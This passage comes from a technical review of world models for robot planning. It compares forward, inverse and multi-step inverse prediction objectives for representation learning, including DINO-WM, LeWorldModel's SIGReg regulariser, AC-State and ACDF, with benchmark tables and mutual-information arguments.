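PLDM, a world model from Sobal and colleagues, applies these penalties to forward prediction from actions. It needs seven loss terms with six adjustable weights. The penalties also constrain only variances and covariances, which, as *QQWorld* (2026) points out, do not determine the full shape of a distribution.

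### A frozen encoder

The simplest remedy for collapse is to train the encoder on something else first and then keep it fixed. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses DINOv2, which was trained on about 142 million unlabeled images, and trains only a forward predictor on top. DINOv2 divides a frame into 196 patches and describes each with 384 numbers. The predictor receives the patch descriptions of up to three frames, with the action attached to every patch, and predicts all the patch descriptions of the next frame. Collapse is impossible because the targets are fixed.

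A predictor that processes three frames together can take another shortcut by copying the answer from a later frame, unless a mask hides that frame. In Push-T, the block-pushing task, planning succeeded on 92% of goals with the mask and 8% without it.

On Push-T, DINO-WM succeeded 90% of the time in the main comparison, against 30% for DreamerV3, a world model that learns by reconstructing pictures and that Zhou and colleagues trained here without rewards. When DINO-WM used DINOv2's single summary vector for the whole frame instead of its patch features, success fell to 44%. The encoder learns nothing from the actions, because all its features come from still pictures. DINO-WM therefore shows that forward prediction can support planning, but not whether it can produce good features. Planning is also slow, taking 53 seconds per round on the researchers' graphics card.

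### LeWorldModel

PBL and SPR used forward prediction to help agents that were learning from reward, but neither used its predictor to plan. Much of this line of work has since moved to reward-free world models, which are trained on logged data and then used for planning. Pixel prediction is still used in learned simulators such as Genie, where images are the intended output.

*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, March 2026) trains the encoder and predictor together from pixels. The encoder is a small vision transformer with about 5 million weights, which cuts the image into patches and relates them to one another. It reduces a frame of 224 by 224 pixels to 192 numbers. The predictor is a second transformer with about 10 million weights. The action rescales and shifts the values inside every layer of the predictor. These adjustments start at zero, so the action's influence grows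 gradually during training. Each prediction covers five consecutive actions, and the whole model trains on one graphics card in a few hours.

The loss has two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, \mathrm{SIGReg}(Z)$$

Here $\hat z_{t+1}$ is the predicted representation, $Z$ is a batch of representations, and $\lambda$ is normally 0.1. Maes and colleagues do not block gradients or keep a second encoder. SIGReg, which comes from *LeJEPA*, pushes the batch towards an isotropic Gaussian, which has the same spread in every direction and no correlation between directions.

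Testing the shape of a cloud in 192 dimensions is difficult, so SIGReg tests many one-dimensional shadows of it. It draws a random direction $u$ and projects each representation onto it, which gives one number $h_n = u \cdot z_n$ per frame. It then compares these $N$ numbers with a standard bell curve:

$$T = \int w(t)\, \left| \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} e^{i t h_n} - e^{-t^2/2} \right|^2 dt$$

The first expression inside the bars is the characteristic function of the batch, which determines its distribution. The second is the characteristic function of the Gaussian, and $w$ is a weight that keeps the integral finite. SIGReg is the average of $T$ over 1,024 random directions. By a theorem of Cramér and Wold, a distribution is Gaussian if its projection onto every direction is Gaussian.

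The constant encoder fails this test whatever its constant. It makes all the $h_n$ equal, so the first expression has size 1 for every $t$. At $t = 2$ the second is 0.14, so the squared gap is at least 0.75.

### What the Gaussian term lets through

The theorem applies to infinitely many directions and samples, and real batches are small. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, built batches of 256 representations with 64 numbers each that used only 32 of the 64 dimensions. SIGReg's test accepted 90% of them as Gaussian. Their analysis shows why. If a representation fills $r$ of its $d$ dimensions evenly, its spread differs from one random direction to another with variance

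$$\frac{2(d - r)}{r(d + 2)}$$

A truly Gaussian batch of $N$ samples also shows differences by chance, with a variance of about $2/N$. The test can detect the missing dimensions only if the two variances are clearly different. For LeWorldModel, with $d = 192$ and a batch size of 128, they are equal when $r$ is about 76. By this rough estimate, its safeguard rules out complete collapse but would barely detect the loss of more than half the dimensions. Neither formula includes the number of random directions, which may be why Maes and colleagues found that changing it made little difference.

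Das and Chaudhari also dispute the choice of an isotropic Gaussian as the target. Balestriero and LeCun chose it because any uneven cloud of representations makes a linear probe worse on some possible task. That reason concerns the worst case over all tasks, and an uneven cloud may suit the tasks people care about better. On photographs, Das and Chaudhari's looser regulariser matched the accuracy of LeJEPA and its variants with 4.7 times fewer passes through the data.

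A more serious problem for an agent is that the Gaussian term controls how much the representations spread but not what they record. If the training clips came from many rooms, each with its own wallpaper, an encoder that recorded only the wallpaper could satisfy both the Gaussian and prediction terms. Wallpaper varies across the batch but stays the same within a clip, so the next representation is easy to predict. *Motion-guided Contrastive Regularization For Latent World Models* (2026) reports this failure, which it calls static collapse, in scenes with complex backgrounds, along with a marked drop in planning success. One fix, from *Temporally Centered SIGReg Improves LeWorldModel Representations for Robot Policy Learning* (2026), is to subtract what stays constant through a clip before applying the Gaussian test, so that unchanging content can't supply the spread.

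The inverse term of Ivashkov and colleagues also prevents collapse, and a model can use it together with SIGReg, the Gaussian term. *LeWAM* (2026) describes a model that uses SIGReg and also learns to predict actions. On Push-T, planning improved the model's success by 14.7 points with SIGReg and by 2.7 without it, so SIGReg seems to do more than prevent collapse.

### How well LeWorldModel plans

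LeWorldModel plans by the same sampling search as the model of Ivashkov and colleagues. Each action sequence covers 25 moves, so the predictor runs five times, taking its own output as the next input. The search takes 30 rounds on Push-T and 10 on the other tasks. The agent carries out the plan, then replans from what it observes. The model is differentiable, so gradient descent on the actions is also possible, but it did worse. On Push-T it reached 84% with the best optimiser, against 96% with sampling.

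Maes and colleagues compared the model with PLDM and DINO-WM on four tasks, three of them familiar from the work of Ivashkov and colleagues. In the fourth, Cube, a simulated robot arm picks up a cube and places it somewhere else. Gao and Xu (2026), in *Fast LeWorldModel*, list the success rates in per cent:

| Task | PLDM | DINO-WM | LeWorldModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 78 | 74 | 96 |
| Reacher | 78 | 79 | 86 |
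| Cube | 65 | 86 | 74 |
| TwoRoom | 97 | 100 | 87 |

LeWorldModel wins on Push-T and Reacher, comes second on Cube and last on TwoRoom, the simplest task. Its margin over DINO-WM on Push-T is doubtful. When Maes and colleagues repeated that test with three training seeds, DINO-WM scored 92%, which puts LeWorldModel ahead by only two episodes out of 50. DINO-WM's first score was probably lower because they usually withheld the agent's own position readings, which the original DINO-WM receives. The comparison with PLDM is also weakened because Maes and colleagues tuned PLDM's six weights only on Push-T and used them for every task, and those weights switch off its inverse-prediction term. All the goals were only 25 steps ahead on a recorded path.

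LeWorldModel's clearest advantage over DINO-WM is speed. It uses one vector per frame instead of 196 and plans up to 48 times faster. When Maes and colleagues gave both models the same amount of computation, LeWorldModel did better on Cube too.

The LeWorldModel paper suggests that its model does badly on TwoRoom because a scene with so few moving parts can't fill a 192-dimensional Gaussian. Two findings count against this explanation. Probes recovered the agent's position from LeWorldModel as accurately as from PLDM, which planned better. Gao and Xu also kept the Gaussian term but replaced the predictor with one that jumps straight from the current frame to the result of a whole action sequence, and success on TwoRoom rose from 87% to 98%. Errors that build up over successive predictions seem the likelier cause, though Gao and Xu also retrained the encoder, which may have contributed to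 the improvement.

Adding pixel prediction lowered success in both world models. LeWorldModel's success rate fell from 96% to 86% on Push-T when it was also trained to reconstruct the frame, and DINO-WM's fell from 92% to 80% when its predictor was trained to do the same. Each experiment used one task and 50 goals, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

### Probes and surprise

On Push-T, Maes and colleagues trained linear probes to recover the physical state from each model's representation. The figures are correlations with the true values:

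| Quantity | PLDM | DINO-WM | LeWorldModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's position | 0.955 | 0.977 | 0.974 |
| Block's position | 0.938 | 0.997 | 0.986 |
| Block's angle | 0.745 | 0.979 | 0.902 |

LeWorldModel beats PLDM on all three and trails DINO-WM, most clearly on the angle. With a small nonlinear network as the probe, every correlation is at least 0.97, so even PLDM stores the angle, though a linear probe can't fully extract it. Despite its lead, DINO-WM was not the better planner on this task.

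Maes and colleagues also borrowed a test from research on infants, who look longer at events that seem impossible. They defined the model's surprise as the gap between the future it predicts and the one that occurs, and measured it on recordings from TwoRoom, Push-T and Cube. In some recordings an object changed colour partway through, and in others objects jumped to random positions. LeWorldModel's surprise rose sharply after the jumps in all three settings. It rose less after colour changes, and not to a statistically significant degree. PLDM and DINO-WM reacted to both kinds of change in TwoRoom and Push-T. On Cube, DINO-WM's surprise did not rise significantly after either, and PLDM's rose only weakly.

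Maes and colleagues take this as a sign that LeWorldModel is more sensitive to physics than to appearance. A simpler explanation is that its representation mostly encodes position. A random jump is usually much larger than any movement in the training data, so any forward model that tracks position should have a large prediction error. A block that slid a normal distance with nothing touching it would be a harder test.

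### Errors that all actions share

Models that predict representations still have the weakness that Oh and colleagues found when predicting pixels, where a network without the action scored almost as well as one with it. Min and colleagues repeatedly restored a simulator to the same state, ran different action sequences from it, and split each model's error into a part common to all the sequences and a part that concerns how their outcomes differ. The common part made up 62% to 89% of LeWorldModel's error. A planner needs the differences to choose between sequences, but they contribute the smaller share of the loss.

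The size of each part is a poor guide to which one to correct. Min and colleagues replaced one part at a time with its true value in four other world models. In six of 16 pairings of model and task, correcting the differences led to better choices than correcting the common part, even though it left more total error. But for LeWorldModel on Push-T and Reacher, correcting the common part helped more.

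Min and colleagues also tested whether ranking errors came from the encoder or the predictor. They ranked 300 candidate plans twice, once by the predicted outcomes and once by the model's encoding of the real outcomes. On Reacher, the correlation between LeWorldModel's ranking and the true one rose from 0.464 with predicted outcomes to 0.975 with real ones, so its encoder was adequate and the errors came from its predictor. On Push-T it rose from 0.193 to 0.631, so some of the error came from the encoder or from using distance as a cost. On Cube the correlation was near zero either way for all five kinds of model they tested, including DINO-WM with its frozen encoder.

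## Predicting the action from its effect

The target of inverse prediction is the action that the agent recorded, which the encoder can't alter. A constant encoder, which reaches zero error in forward prediction, therefore does badly here. It gives the inverse network identical inputs for every transition, so the network can only give the same answer every time. Under squared error the best constant answer is the average action, which leaves an error of

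$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert a_t - \mathbb{E}[a_t] \rVert^2$$

In the two-dot scene the average shift is zero, so a network that always predicted the average would be wrong by the full shift every time. The network can do better only if the representations carry some information about the action, so a model whose inverse error is below this value hasn't collapsed completely.

### What the encoder can leave out

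Suppose a camera films a robot arm in front of a window, with clouds drifting past. To predict whether the arm moved left or right, the inverse network needs the arm's position before and after. It doesn't need the clouds or the colour of the table, so the encoder can drop both without raising the inverse error. Inverse prediction therefore favours controllable features.

But the inverse loss doesn't force the encoder to drop them, because an encoder that copied the whole picture would let the inverse network find the action just as well. Something else has to make the encoder discard them. Some methods limit how much the representation can hold. Ivashkov and colleagues rely on the forward loss. A dot that jumps at random is impossible to predict, so recording it raises the forward error without lowering the inverse error. That argument doesn't extend to predictable distractors. Recording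 a cloud that always drifts at the same speed adds almost nothing to either loss, so the two losses give the encoder little reason to drop it.

Some things that the agent can't change still matter for identifying its actions. If a post blocks the arm, the same command has a different visible effect beside the post than elsewhere. Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*, therefore include such obstacles in what the encoder should keep. When the arm is already pressed against a wall, however, pushing gently and pushing hard produce the same picture, so no encoder can help the inverse network tell them apart.

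### A poking robot and a curious agent

In *Learning to Poke by Poking* (2016), Pulkit Agrawal and colleagues had a robot poke objects on a table more than 100,000 times over more than 400 hours. Their inverse network received the pictures from before and after each poke and predicted the poke's location, direction and length. A forward network trained alongside it predicted the features of the later picture rather than its pixels, which kept those features predictable. To move an object, the researchers gave the inverse network the current picture and a picture of the goal, and the robot made the predicted poke.

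A year later, *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* used the same two networks to drive exploration. Agrawal and colleagues had used forward prediction only to regularise the features, but here the agent receives a reward whenever its forward network makes a large error, which pushes it towards situations it has not yet learned to predict. If the forward network predicted pixels, a screen full of static would be a permanent source of reward, because static is unpredictable. The curiosity module instead measures the error on features learned by inverse prediction. Static doesn't help to identify the agent's action, so the encoder can ignore it and the agent gets little reward for watching it.

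### The sensorimotor world model

Ivashkov and colleagues use only the inverse loss to prevent collapse. Their model takes its encoder and forward predictor almost unchanged from LeWorldModel, removes the Gaussian term, and adds an inverse network with about 100,000 weights. They point out that both the forward and inverse errors update the encoder, whereas only the inverse error did in the curiosity module.

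In a scene with a single dot, setting $\lambda$, the weight of the inverse term, to zero made the encoder map every position of the dot to practically the same point. With the inverse term restored, the encoder mapped a square grid of dot positions to a nearly square grid in the representation, so neighbouring positions stayed neighbours.

They then varied what the agent could control. To count how many numbers the encoder was really using, they applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of representations varies most. In each of four scenes the variation dropped sharply after a certain number of components, although the representation always had 64 numbers available:

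| Scene | Coordinates of all dots | Numbers in the action | Significant components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two dots, each with its own shift | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Two dots that share one shift | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| One controlled dot and one random dot | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Two independent dots, a pair that shares a shift, and a random dot | 10 | 6 | 6 |

The count depends on what the agent can change rather than on what the picture contains. No action changes the gap between the two dots that move together, so the encoder doesn't have to record it.

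In richer tasks, the number of components can differ from the number of actions. Reacher has two joint angles, but its representation varied appreciably along four components. An angle returns to its starting value after a full turn, so the natural way to represent it is as a point on a circle, which takes two coordinates per joint.

Ivashkov and colleagues compared their model's planning with that of a version that used the Gaussian term in place of the inverse term. The two did about equally well on TwoRoom, Reacher and Push-T. On Cube, the only three-dimensional task of the four, the inverse version succeeded 84% of the time and the Gaussian version 59%, averaged over five training seeds. With more distant goals, the inverse version kept its success rate on TwoRoom and Cube, while the Gaussian version fell sharply on TwoRoom and stayed lower on Cube, and both got worse on Push-T.

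The 25-point gap on Cube probably overstates the advantage. Maes and colleagues reported 74% for LeWorldModel on this task, with a predictor that received three frames of history, while Ivashkov and colleagues gave both of their models one. Ivashkov and colleagues also tuned $\lambda$ for each task but kept the weight of the Gaussian term fixed. Still, their 84% is close to the 86% that DINO-WM reached with its frozen encoder.

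The representation is weakest on the block's orientation in Push-T, where a linear probe scored 0.66, against 0.93 for the Gaussian version. A small nonlinear probe narrowed the difference to 0.88 against 0.99, so the encoder had stored much of the orientation in a form that a linear probe can't read, but it had also lost some. One plausible reason is that the agent's own movement usually reveals the action, and the block matters only during contact. That explanation is incomplete, though, because the gripper's movement also reveals the action in Cube, where a linear probe still recovered the cube's position almost perfectly (0.998).

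Ivashkov and colleagues acknowledge that their encoder may discard information that some later task needs, and consider this "a feature rather than a bug". That view is reasonable for an agent whose tasks all involve the actions it trained with, but less convincing for Push-T, where the goal includes the block's orientation.

### How one-step prediction merges distant states

In the experiments above, the encoder dropped things the agent can't control, but one-step inverse prediction can also let an encoder drop things the agent does control.

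Suppose an agent controls a clock hand with twelve positions and can turn it one hour forward, turn it one hour back, or leave it alone. The encoder stores only the remainder when the hour is divided by three, so 12, 3, 6 and 9 get the code 0, while 1, 4, 7 and 10 get the code 1, and the rest get the code 2. If the code goes from 0 to 1, the hand moved forward. If it goes from 0 to 2, the hand moved back, and if it stays at 0, the hand did not move. The same holds from the other codes, so the inverse network can identify every action without error. Yet the representation can't distinguish 12 o'clock from 6 o'clock, so a planner using it would treat a goal of 6 as already reached when the hand is at 12.

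Adding the forward loss doesn't help here. The next code follows exactly from the current code and the action, so both losses are zero. They are also zero for an encoder that stores the hour, so an encoder can minimize them with or without the merger. In the dot scenes, the loss didn't prevent this kind of wrapping around either, but the encoder learned a plain map of positions, perhaps because a smooth map is easier for a network to learn.

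Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2021) give the general condition in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics*. Merging two observations is always consistent with one-step inverse prediction if no single observation can lead to both in one step. On the dial, the hand can reach 12 in one step from 11, 12 or 1, and 3 from 2, 3 or 4. These starting points don't overlap, so the inverse network never has to tell 12 from 3 as outcomes from the same starting point.

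### Looking several steps ahead

Separating the two observations by several steps fixes this. From 12, the hand can reach 3 in three steps only if the first step is forward, and 9 only if the first step is back. If it is at 12 again after three steps, the first step could have been any of the three actions. The code with three values gives all these outcomes the same label, so a network using it to predict the first action can at best predict the average of the action probabilities across them. An encoder that separates 12, 3 and 9 gets a lower loss.

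Efroni and colleagues built this idea into an algorithm called PPE. In their example, an agent walks past a pond, and its camera records ducks, ripples and changing light along with the path. PPE starts each episode from nearly the same state, runs many sequences of actions, and trains a classifier to predict from the final observation which sequence was run. If the classifier can't distinguish two sequences, they must have ended in the same controllable state, regardless of what was happening on the pond, and the algorithm drops one of them. It then extends the remaining sequences by one action and repeats. The amount of data PPE needs grows with the number of controllable states but does not depend directly on the number of exogenous ones.

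They tested PPE on a seven-by-seven grid world with coloured ellipses drifting over the picture. With 200,000 episodes per time step, it no longer merged any two sequences that ended in different states. It kept some duplicates, but these only add unnecessary work.

Restarting from the same state is impractical for most real systems. Lamb and colleagues removed that requirement with a method called AC-State, which can learn from one long recording. It takes two observations that are $k$ steps apart, with $k$ drawn at random between 1 and a limit $K$, and predicts only the first action:

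$$-\log P\big(a_t \mid f(o_t),\, f(o_{t+k}),\, k\big)$$

A bottleneck forces each representation into one of a limited number of discrete codes. The theory selects the encoder with the fewest codes among those that reach the lowest inverse loss. Without the requirement to use the fewest codes, an encoder that passed the whole observation through would also qualify.

Lamb and colleagues tested AC-State on a real robot arm that moves between nine positions, with a television, flashing lights and drinking-bird toys in view. AC-State recovered the nine positions perfectly. A one-step inverse model merged three positions that are far apart. An autoencoder, which learns by reconstructing the image, merged positions in which the arm looked similar.

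Lamb and colleagues' proof that the method finds exactly the controllable state assumes that there are finitely many controllable states, that the agent can get from any of them to any other, and that its actions affect them deterministically. The policy that gathered the data must also try enough actions everywhere and must not depend on exogenous features, which rules out data from the person who steers the controlled dot after the random one. Assuming a finite number of states excludes continuous control, and Lamb and colleagues say it also makes an arm with many joints infeasible, because there are too many combinations of joint positions.

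### Where looking ahead still fails

Levine, Stone and Zhang (2024), in *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need*, found two gaps in this proof. The limit $K$ that Lamb and colleagues used can be too small. They set it to the diameter $D$, the largest number of steps the agent needs to get from one controllable state to another along the shortest route.

The counterexample has four states, a, b, c and d, with a diameter of 3. The agent's choice has an effect only in state a. One step after a, it can be in b or d; after two steps, in a or c; and after three, in a, b or d. Up to that point, c and d are never possible after the same number of steps. Because the inverse network is given the number of steps, an encoder trained with $K = 3$ can merge c and d without making the predictions worse. After four steps the agent can be in either, depending on its choice in a. Levine and colleagues prove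 that looking $2D^2 + D$ steps ahead is always enough when the dynamics are not periodic, and that in the worst case the necessary number grows with the square of $D$.

When the dynamics are periodic, no number of steps is enough to make the encoder distinguish every state. For example, a walker might keep returning to a fork. The left branch passes through b and then c, the right branch through d and then e, and both lead back to the fork on the third step. The walker's position reveals the choice after one step (b or d) and after two (c or e), but not after three. The encoder therefore needs to record only "left branch" or "right branch", so it can merge b with c and d with e, however many steps ahead the training uses.

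This merged representation is useless for planning, because someone who knows only that the walker is on the left branch can't tell whether the next step ends at the fork. A forward predictor would reveal the problem, because the state after "left branch" is sometimes "left branch" again and sometimes the fork, so the forward error can't reach zero. Levine and colleagues' method, ACDF, adds a forward loss on the representations to the multi-step inverse loss. They prove that, under assumptions similar to Lamb and colleagues', any encoder that minimises the sum is correct.

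Levine and colleagues trained AC-State and ACDF 20 times each on pictures of nine copies of a maze, of which the agent controls only one. In the ordinary version, both methods produced an encoder good enough for planning in all 20 runs. In a periodic version, AC-State succeeded in one run and ACDF in 19. Levine and colleagues describe the failures as "edge cases", since AC-State works with $K = D$ if there is even one state in which the agent can stay put. The dial has such states because the agent can leave the hand alone, but many real systems, such as an aircraft in flight, have none.

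Ivashkov and colleagues acknowledge that none of these guarantees covers their model. Its states and actions are continuous, it has no bottleneck, and its inverse network predicts across one interval between frames, although that interval contains five actions.

### What forward prediction merges

ACDF adds forward prediction to repair a fault in inverse prediction. The reverse, adding inverse prediction to repair a fault in forward prediction, is at least as relevant for the world models of 2026, most of which start from a forward loss. *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) considers two actions, $a_1$ and $a_2$, that lead from the same state to visibly different outcomes. If the encoder gives both outcomes the same representation, the forward predictor can output that representation for either action and have zero error on these two transitions.

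The inverse network receives identical inputs for both transitions and must give a single answer $b$. If $a_1$ occurs with probability $p$ and each action consists of $d$ numbers, its average error satisfies

$$\frac{p\,\lVert b - a_1 \rVert^2 + (1-p)\,\lVert b - a_2 \rVert^2}{d} \;\ge\; \frac{p(1-p)}{d}\,\lVert a_1 - a_2 \rVert^2$$

The right-hand side is positive whenever the actions differ. If a dot moves ten pixels left or right with equal probability, the best single prediction is no movement, which is always wrong by ten pixels. The formula gives the square of this error, $\tfrac{1}{4} \times 20^2 = 100$.

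The proposition shows that forward prediction allows this merger but not that trained encoders commit it. Shi and colleagues didn't measure merging directly. They tested a consequence, which is that inverse prediction should help more when there are other things for the encoder to record. They took one set of recorded trajectories and rendered it either in a single appearance or in 24 (36 for TwoRoom), with different colours and backgrounds, giving each trajectory one appearance. Then they trained LeWorldModel's architecture with its forward and Gaussian terms, with and without an added inverse term. Planning success, in per cent:

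| Task | One appearance, no inverse term | One appearance, inverse term | Many appearances, no inverse term | Many appearances, inverse term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 72.2 | 87.5 | 9.1 | 77.2 |
| TwoRoom | 88.5 | 91.1 | 53.2 | 97.3 |
| Cube | 60.9 | 71.1 | 60.7 | 75.4 |
| Reacher | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The collapse to 9.1% on Push-T resembles the wallpaper problem from the previous section, in which an encoder satisfies the Gaussian term by recording how a clip looks. The physical movements were the same in both conditions, so the change in appearance must be responsible. But the 9.1% partly depends on which trajectory received which appearance. When Shi and colleagues reshuffled this assignment, individual models without the inverse term scored from 5.6% to 61.2%, while those with it scored from 74.2% to 78.4%. Models with the inverse term did better in every comparison, though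 often by less than in the table.

Two further experiments on Push-T indicate that the benefit comes from what the inverse loss does to the encoder. When the researchers trained the inverse network but blocked its gradient from reaching the encoder, success fell from 75.5% to 21.1%, with wide variation between runs. When they kept the gradient but shuffled the actions among the transitions, success fell to 9.4%, so adding the loss isn't enough unless the actions match the pictures.

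The inverse term did not teach the encoder to ignore appearance. A probe could still recover appearance from the features, and success on appearances absent from the training data was 13.4% with the term and 4.2% without it.

### Both representations or the difference between them

Most inverse networks take both representations as input. In *Delta-JEPA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give theirs only the difference, $z_{t+1} - z_t$. They worry that a single representation may contain clues to the action, for example if the agent's position in the later picture is typical of one action. The network could then predict the action without any information about the change. Subtracting removes whatever the two representations share. Their decoder also recovers five successive actions from the difference between the representations at the start and end of the interval.

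Like Ivashkov and colleagues, they use only a forward term and an inverse term. The table gives planning success in per cent, averaged over three seeds, including a version of their own model that receives both representations:

| Task | LeWorldModel | PLDM | Delta-JEPA, both representations | Delta-JEPA, difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 74.9 | 93.7 | 95.9 | 100.0 |
| Reacher | 79.9 | 64.3 | 80.3 | 81.3 |
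| Push-T | 84.5 | 76.1 | 76.5 | 89.1 |
| Cube | 64.1 | 57.3 | 78.6 | 79.3 |

On Cube, nearly all of the gain over LeWorldModel comes from predicting actions at all. The choice of input matters mostly on Push-T, where it makes a 12.6-point difference.

Shi and colleagues found the opposite on Push-T. Their inverse network scored 77.2% when given both representations and 65.8% when given the difference, while on TwoRoom the two versions scored the same. The difference version had a standard deviation of 14.7 points over three runs, so its lower score may be due to chance. The set-ups also differ, since Shi and colleagues kept the Gaussian term and trained on 24 appearances. Their probes show that the model trained with both representations was not relying on clues in one picture, the shortcut that worried Zhang and colleagues. A probe recovered the action from the difference with an $R^2$ of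 0.85, but from the better of the two single representations with an $R^2$ of only 0.25.

In theory, using only the difference can also lose information about the action. Suppose the encoder stores the position of a clock hand's tip. Moving the hand forward from 12 to 1 shifts the tip right and slightly down, and moving it back from 7 to 6 shifts the tip by exactly the same amount in the same direction. An inverse network that received only the difference could not distinguish the two actions unless the encoder stored more than the tip's position. Reacher's joints turn in the same way, but the difference version did no worse there.

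Zhang and colleagues found the same weakness as Ivashkov and colleagues. On Push-T, linear probes recovered the pushing dot's position better from Delta-JEPA than from any of the other models, but they recovered the block's position less well than from LeWorldModel or PLDM (a correlation of 0.93, against 0.98 and 0.97). On Cube, by contrast, Delta-JEPA gave by far the best estimate of the cube's position.

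LeWorldModel's own scores vary between papers, which is a reason for caution with all these margins. On Cube, Maes and colleagues reported 74%, while Zhang's, Shi's and Ivashkov's groups trained it as a baseline and got 64%, 61% and 59%. On Push-T, Maes and colleagues reported 96%, while Zhang's and Shi's groups got 84.5% and 72.2%. The papers differ in training length, history and test goals, so only comparisons within one paper mean much.

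### Actions that fade from longer predictions

An inverse loss on recorded pairs of observations trains the encoder, but a planner also depends on the forward predictor's chain of predictions. In *ActSWM*, Gan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave a model 32 frames of Minecraft and had it predict the next 32 steps twice, first with the player's recorded actions and then with all the actions set to zero. Longer contexts and training on several steps brought the predictions closer to the real future, but the two predicted futures were nearly indistinguishable. The predictor had learned to continue the recent past and largely ignored the actions. Gan and colleagues call this context collapse.

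Their model, ActSWM, applies inverse prediction to the predicted representations as well as the encoded ones, and adds a penalty when the futures with recorded and with zero actions are too similar. It also freezes the inverse network at its random starting weights. The reason lies in a short inequality. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be two transitions, each a pair of successive representations, from which the inverse network recovers the actions $a_1$ and $a_2$ with errors $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$. If the network's output can change by at most $L$ for each unit of change in its input, then

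$$\lVert u_1 - u_2 \rVert \;\ge\; \frac{\lVert a_1 - a_2 \rVert - \epsilon_1 - \epsilon_2}{L}$$

Recovering different actions accurately therefore requires the representations of their transitions to differ, but the minimum difference shrinks as $L$ grows. A trainable inverse network can raise $L$, becoming sensitive to tiny differences, so the loss can fall while the representations stay close together. Freezing the network fixes $L$, so the encoder and predictor have to separate the representations.

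In the Minecraft test, ActSWM's gap between the futures predicted for recorded and zero actions was about 380 times that of the strongest baseline. This is weak evidence by itself, because ActSWM was trained on that same contrast. The planning results are more informative. With the same training data and planner, ActSWM's success rate was up to 45% higher than LeWorldModel's at mining stone and up to 30% higher at building a pillar.

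## Comparing passive, forward and inverse prediction

Each of the three objectives allows an encoder to represent some different situations identically. This was harmless when the encoder ignored the clouds behind the robot arm, but not when it merged 6 with 12 on the clock face. To compare the objectives, we need to define which situations a representation must distinguish.

Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, take theirs from reinforcement learning. Let $Q^*(s, a)$ be the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and chooses the best actions from then on, with later rewards counting for less. They assume that an observation reveals the whole state, so the encoder $f$ can take the state as its input. A representation is sufficient for control if it merges two states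 only when they agree on this quantity for every action:

$$f(s_1) = f(s_2) \;\Rightarrow\; Q^*(s_1, a) = Q^*(s_2, a) \;\text{ for all } a$$

A looser definition of sufficiency would let the encoder merge any states that share a best action. Such a representation can express the optimal policy, but an agent learning from it by trial and error may never find that policy. Rakelly and colleagues therefore use the stricter definition. They call an objective sufficient only if every representation that maximises it is sufficient, so an objective fails if even one of its best solutions merges states that should stay separate.

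### Forward information as a sum

Rakelly and colleagues express each objective as mutual information, written $I$, which is the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. For a single step, the three objectives are

$$\text{passive: } I(z_{t+1}; z_t) \qquad \text{inverse: } I(a_t; z_{t+1} \mid z_t) \qquad \text{forward: } I(z_{t+1}; z_t, a_t)$$

Maximising forward information is provably sufficient for every reward that depends only on the state. Maximising passive or inverse information is not sufficient, and the inverse objective remains insufficient even when the representation must also predict the reward at the current state.

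These quantities differ from the squared-error losses of the earlier sections. If the representation collapses to a constant, the squared prediction error falls to zero, which is its best value. Forward information then takes its worst value, also zero, because a constant representation leaves no uncertainty to reduce.

The proof that forward information suffices uses the fact that later rewards depend on the present only through the states that follow. An encoder that copies the whole state maximizes forward information, so any other encoder that maximizes it must be as informative about the next state as the full state is. Rakelly and colleagues show that such an encoder is also as informative as the full state about total later reward.

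By the chain rule for information, forward information is the sum of the other two quantities:

$$I(z_{t+1}; z_t, a_t) = I(z_{t+1}; z_t) + I(a_t; z_{t+1} \mid z_t)$$

An encoder can therefore maximise the passive part while losing some of the inverse part, or the other way round. Rakelly and colleagues give a small counterexample for each case.

### A merger that passive prediction allows

The counterexample for passive prediction has four states and two actions, and the data come from a policy that picks actions at random. From $s_0$ or $s_3$ the agent moves to $s_1$ or $s_2$, depending on its action, and from $s_1$ or $s_2$ it moves back to $s_0$ or $s_3$. Only $s_2$ gives a reward. The action that leads to $s_2$ from $s_0$ leads to $s_1$ from $s_3$, so the agent has to act differently in $s_0$ and $s_3$ to reach the reward.

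Without the action, the forecast from $s_0$ is the same as the forecast from $s_3$, namely $s_1$ or $s_2$ with equal odds. An encoder can merge the two without losing any passive information, as a count in bits confirms:

| Representation | Passive | Inverse | Forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four states separate | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| $s_0$ and $s_3$ merged | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With separate states, the next state is one of four equally common ones, which is 2 bits of uncertainty, and knowing the current state reduces this to 1 bit. After the merger, the next representation is the merged one half the time and each of the other two a quarter of the time, which is 1.5 bits of uncertainty. Knowing the current representation leaves 1 bit when the agent is in the merged state and none otherwise, or 0.5 bits on average. The current representation therefore provides 1 bit of information about the next one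 with or without the merger. But forward information falls from 2 bits to 1, so maximising it rules out the merger.

Rakelly and colleagues computed the policy that looks best from the merged representation, and it earned a return of 0.5, compared with 1.0 for the optimal policy. In the merged state, either action appears to lead to the reward half the time.

### The traffic light

The counterexample for inverse prediction starts from two states, $s_0$ and $s_1$. The actions $a_0$ and $a_1$ lead to four different outcomes, one for each pair of state and action. Taking $a_0$ in $s_0$ or $a_1$ in $s_1$ leads to a high reward. If the encoder merges $s_0$ and $s_1$, the inverse network can still identify the action from the outcome alone, because only one action leads to each outcome. Merging the states therefore loses no inverse information, but an agent that can't distinguish them again earns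 half the optimal return.

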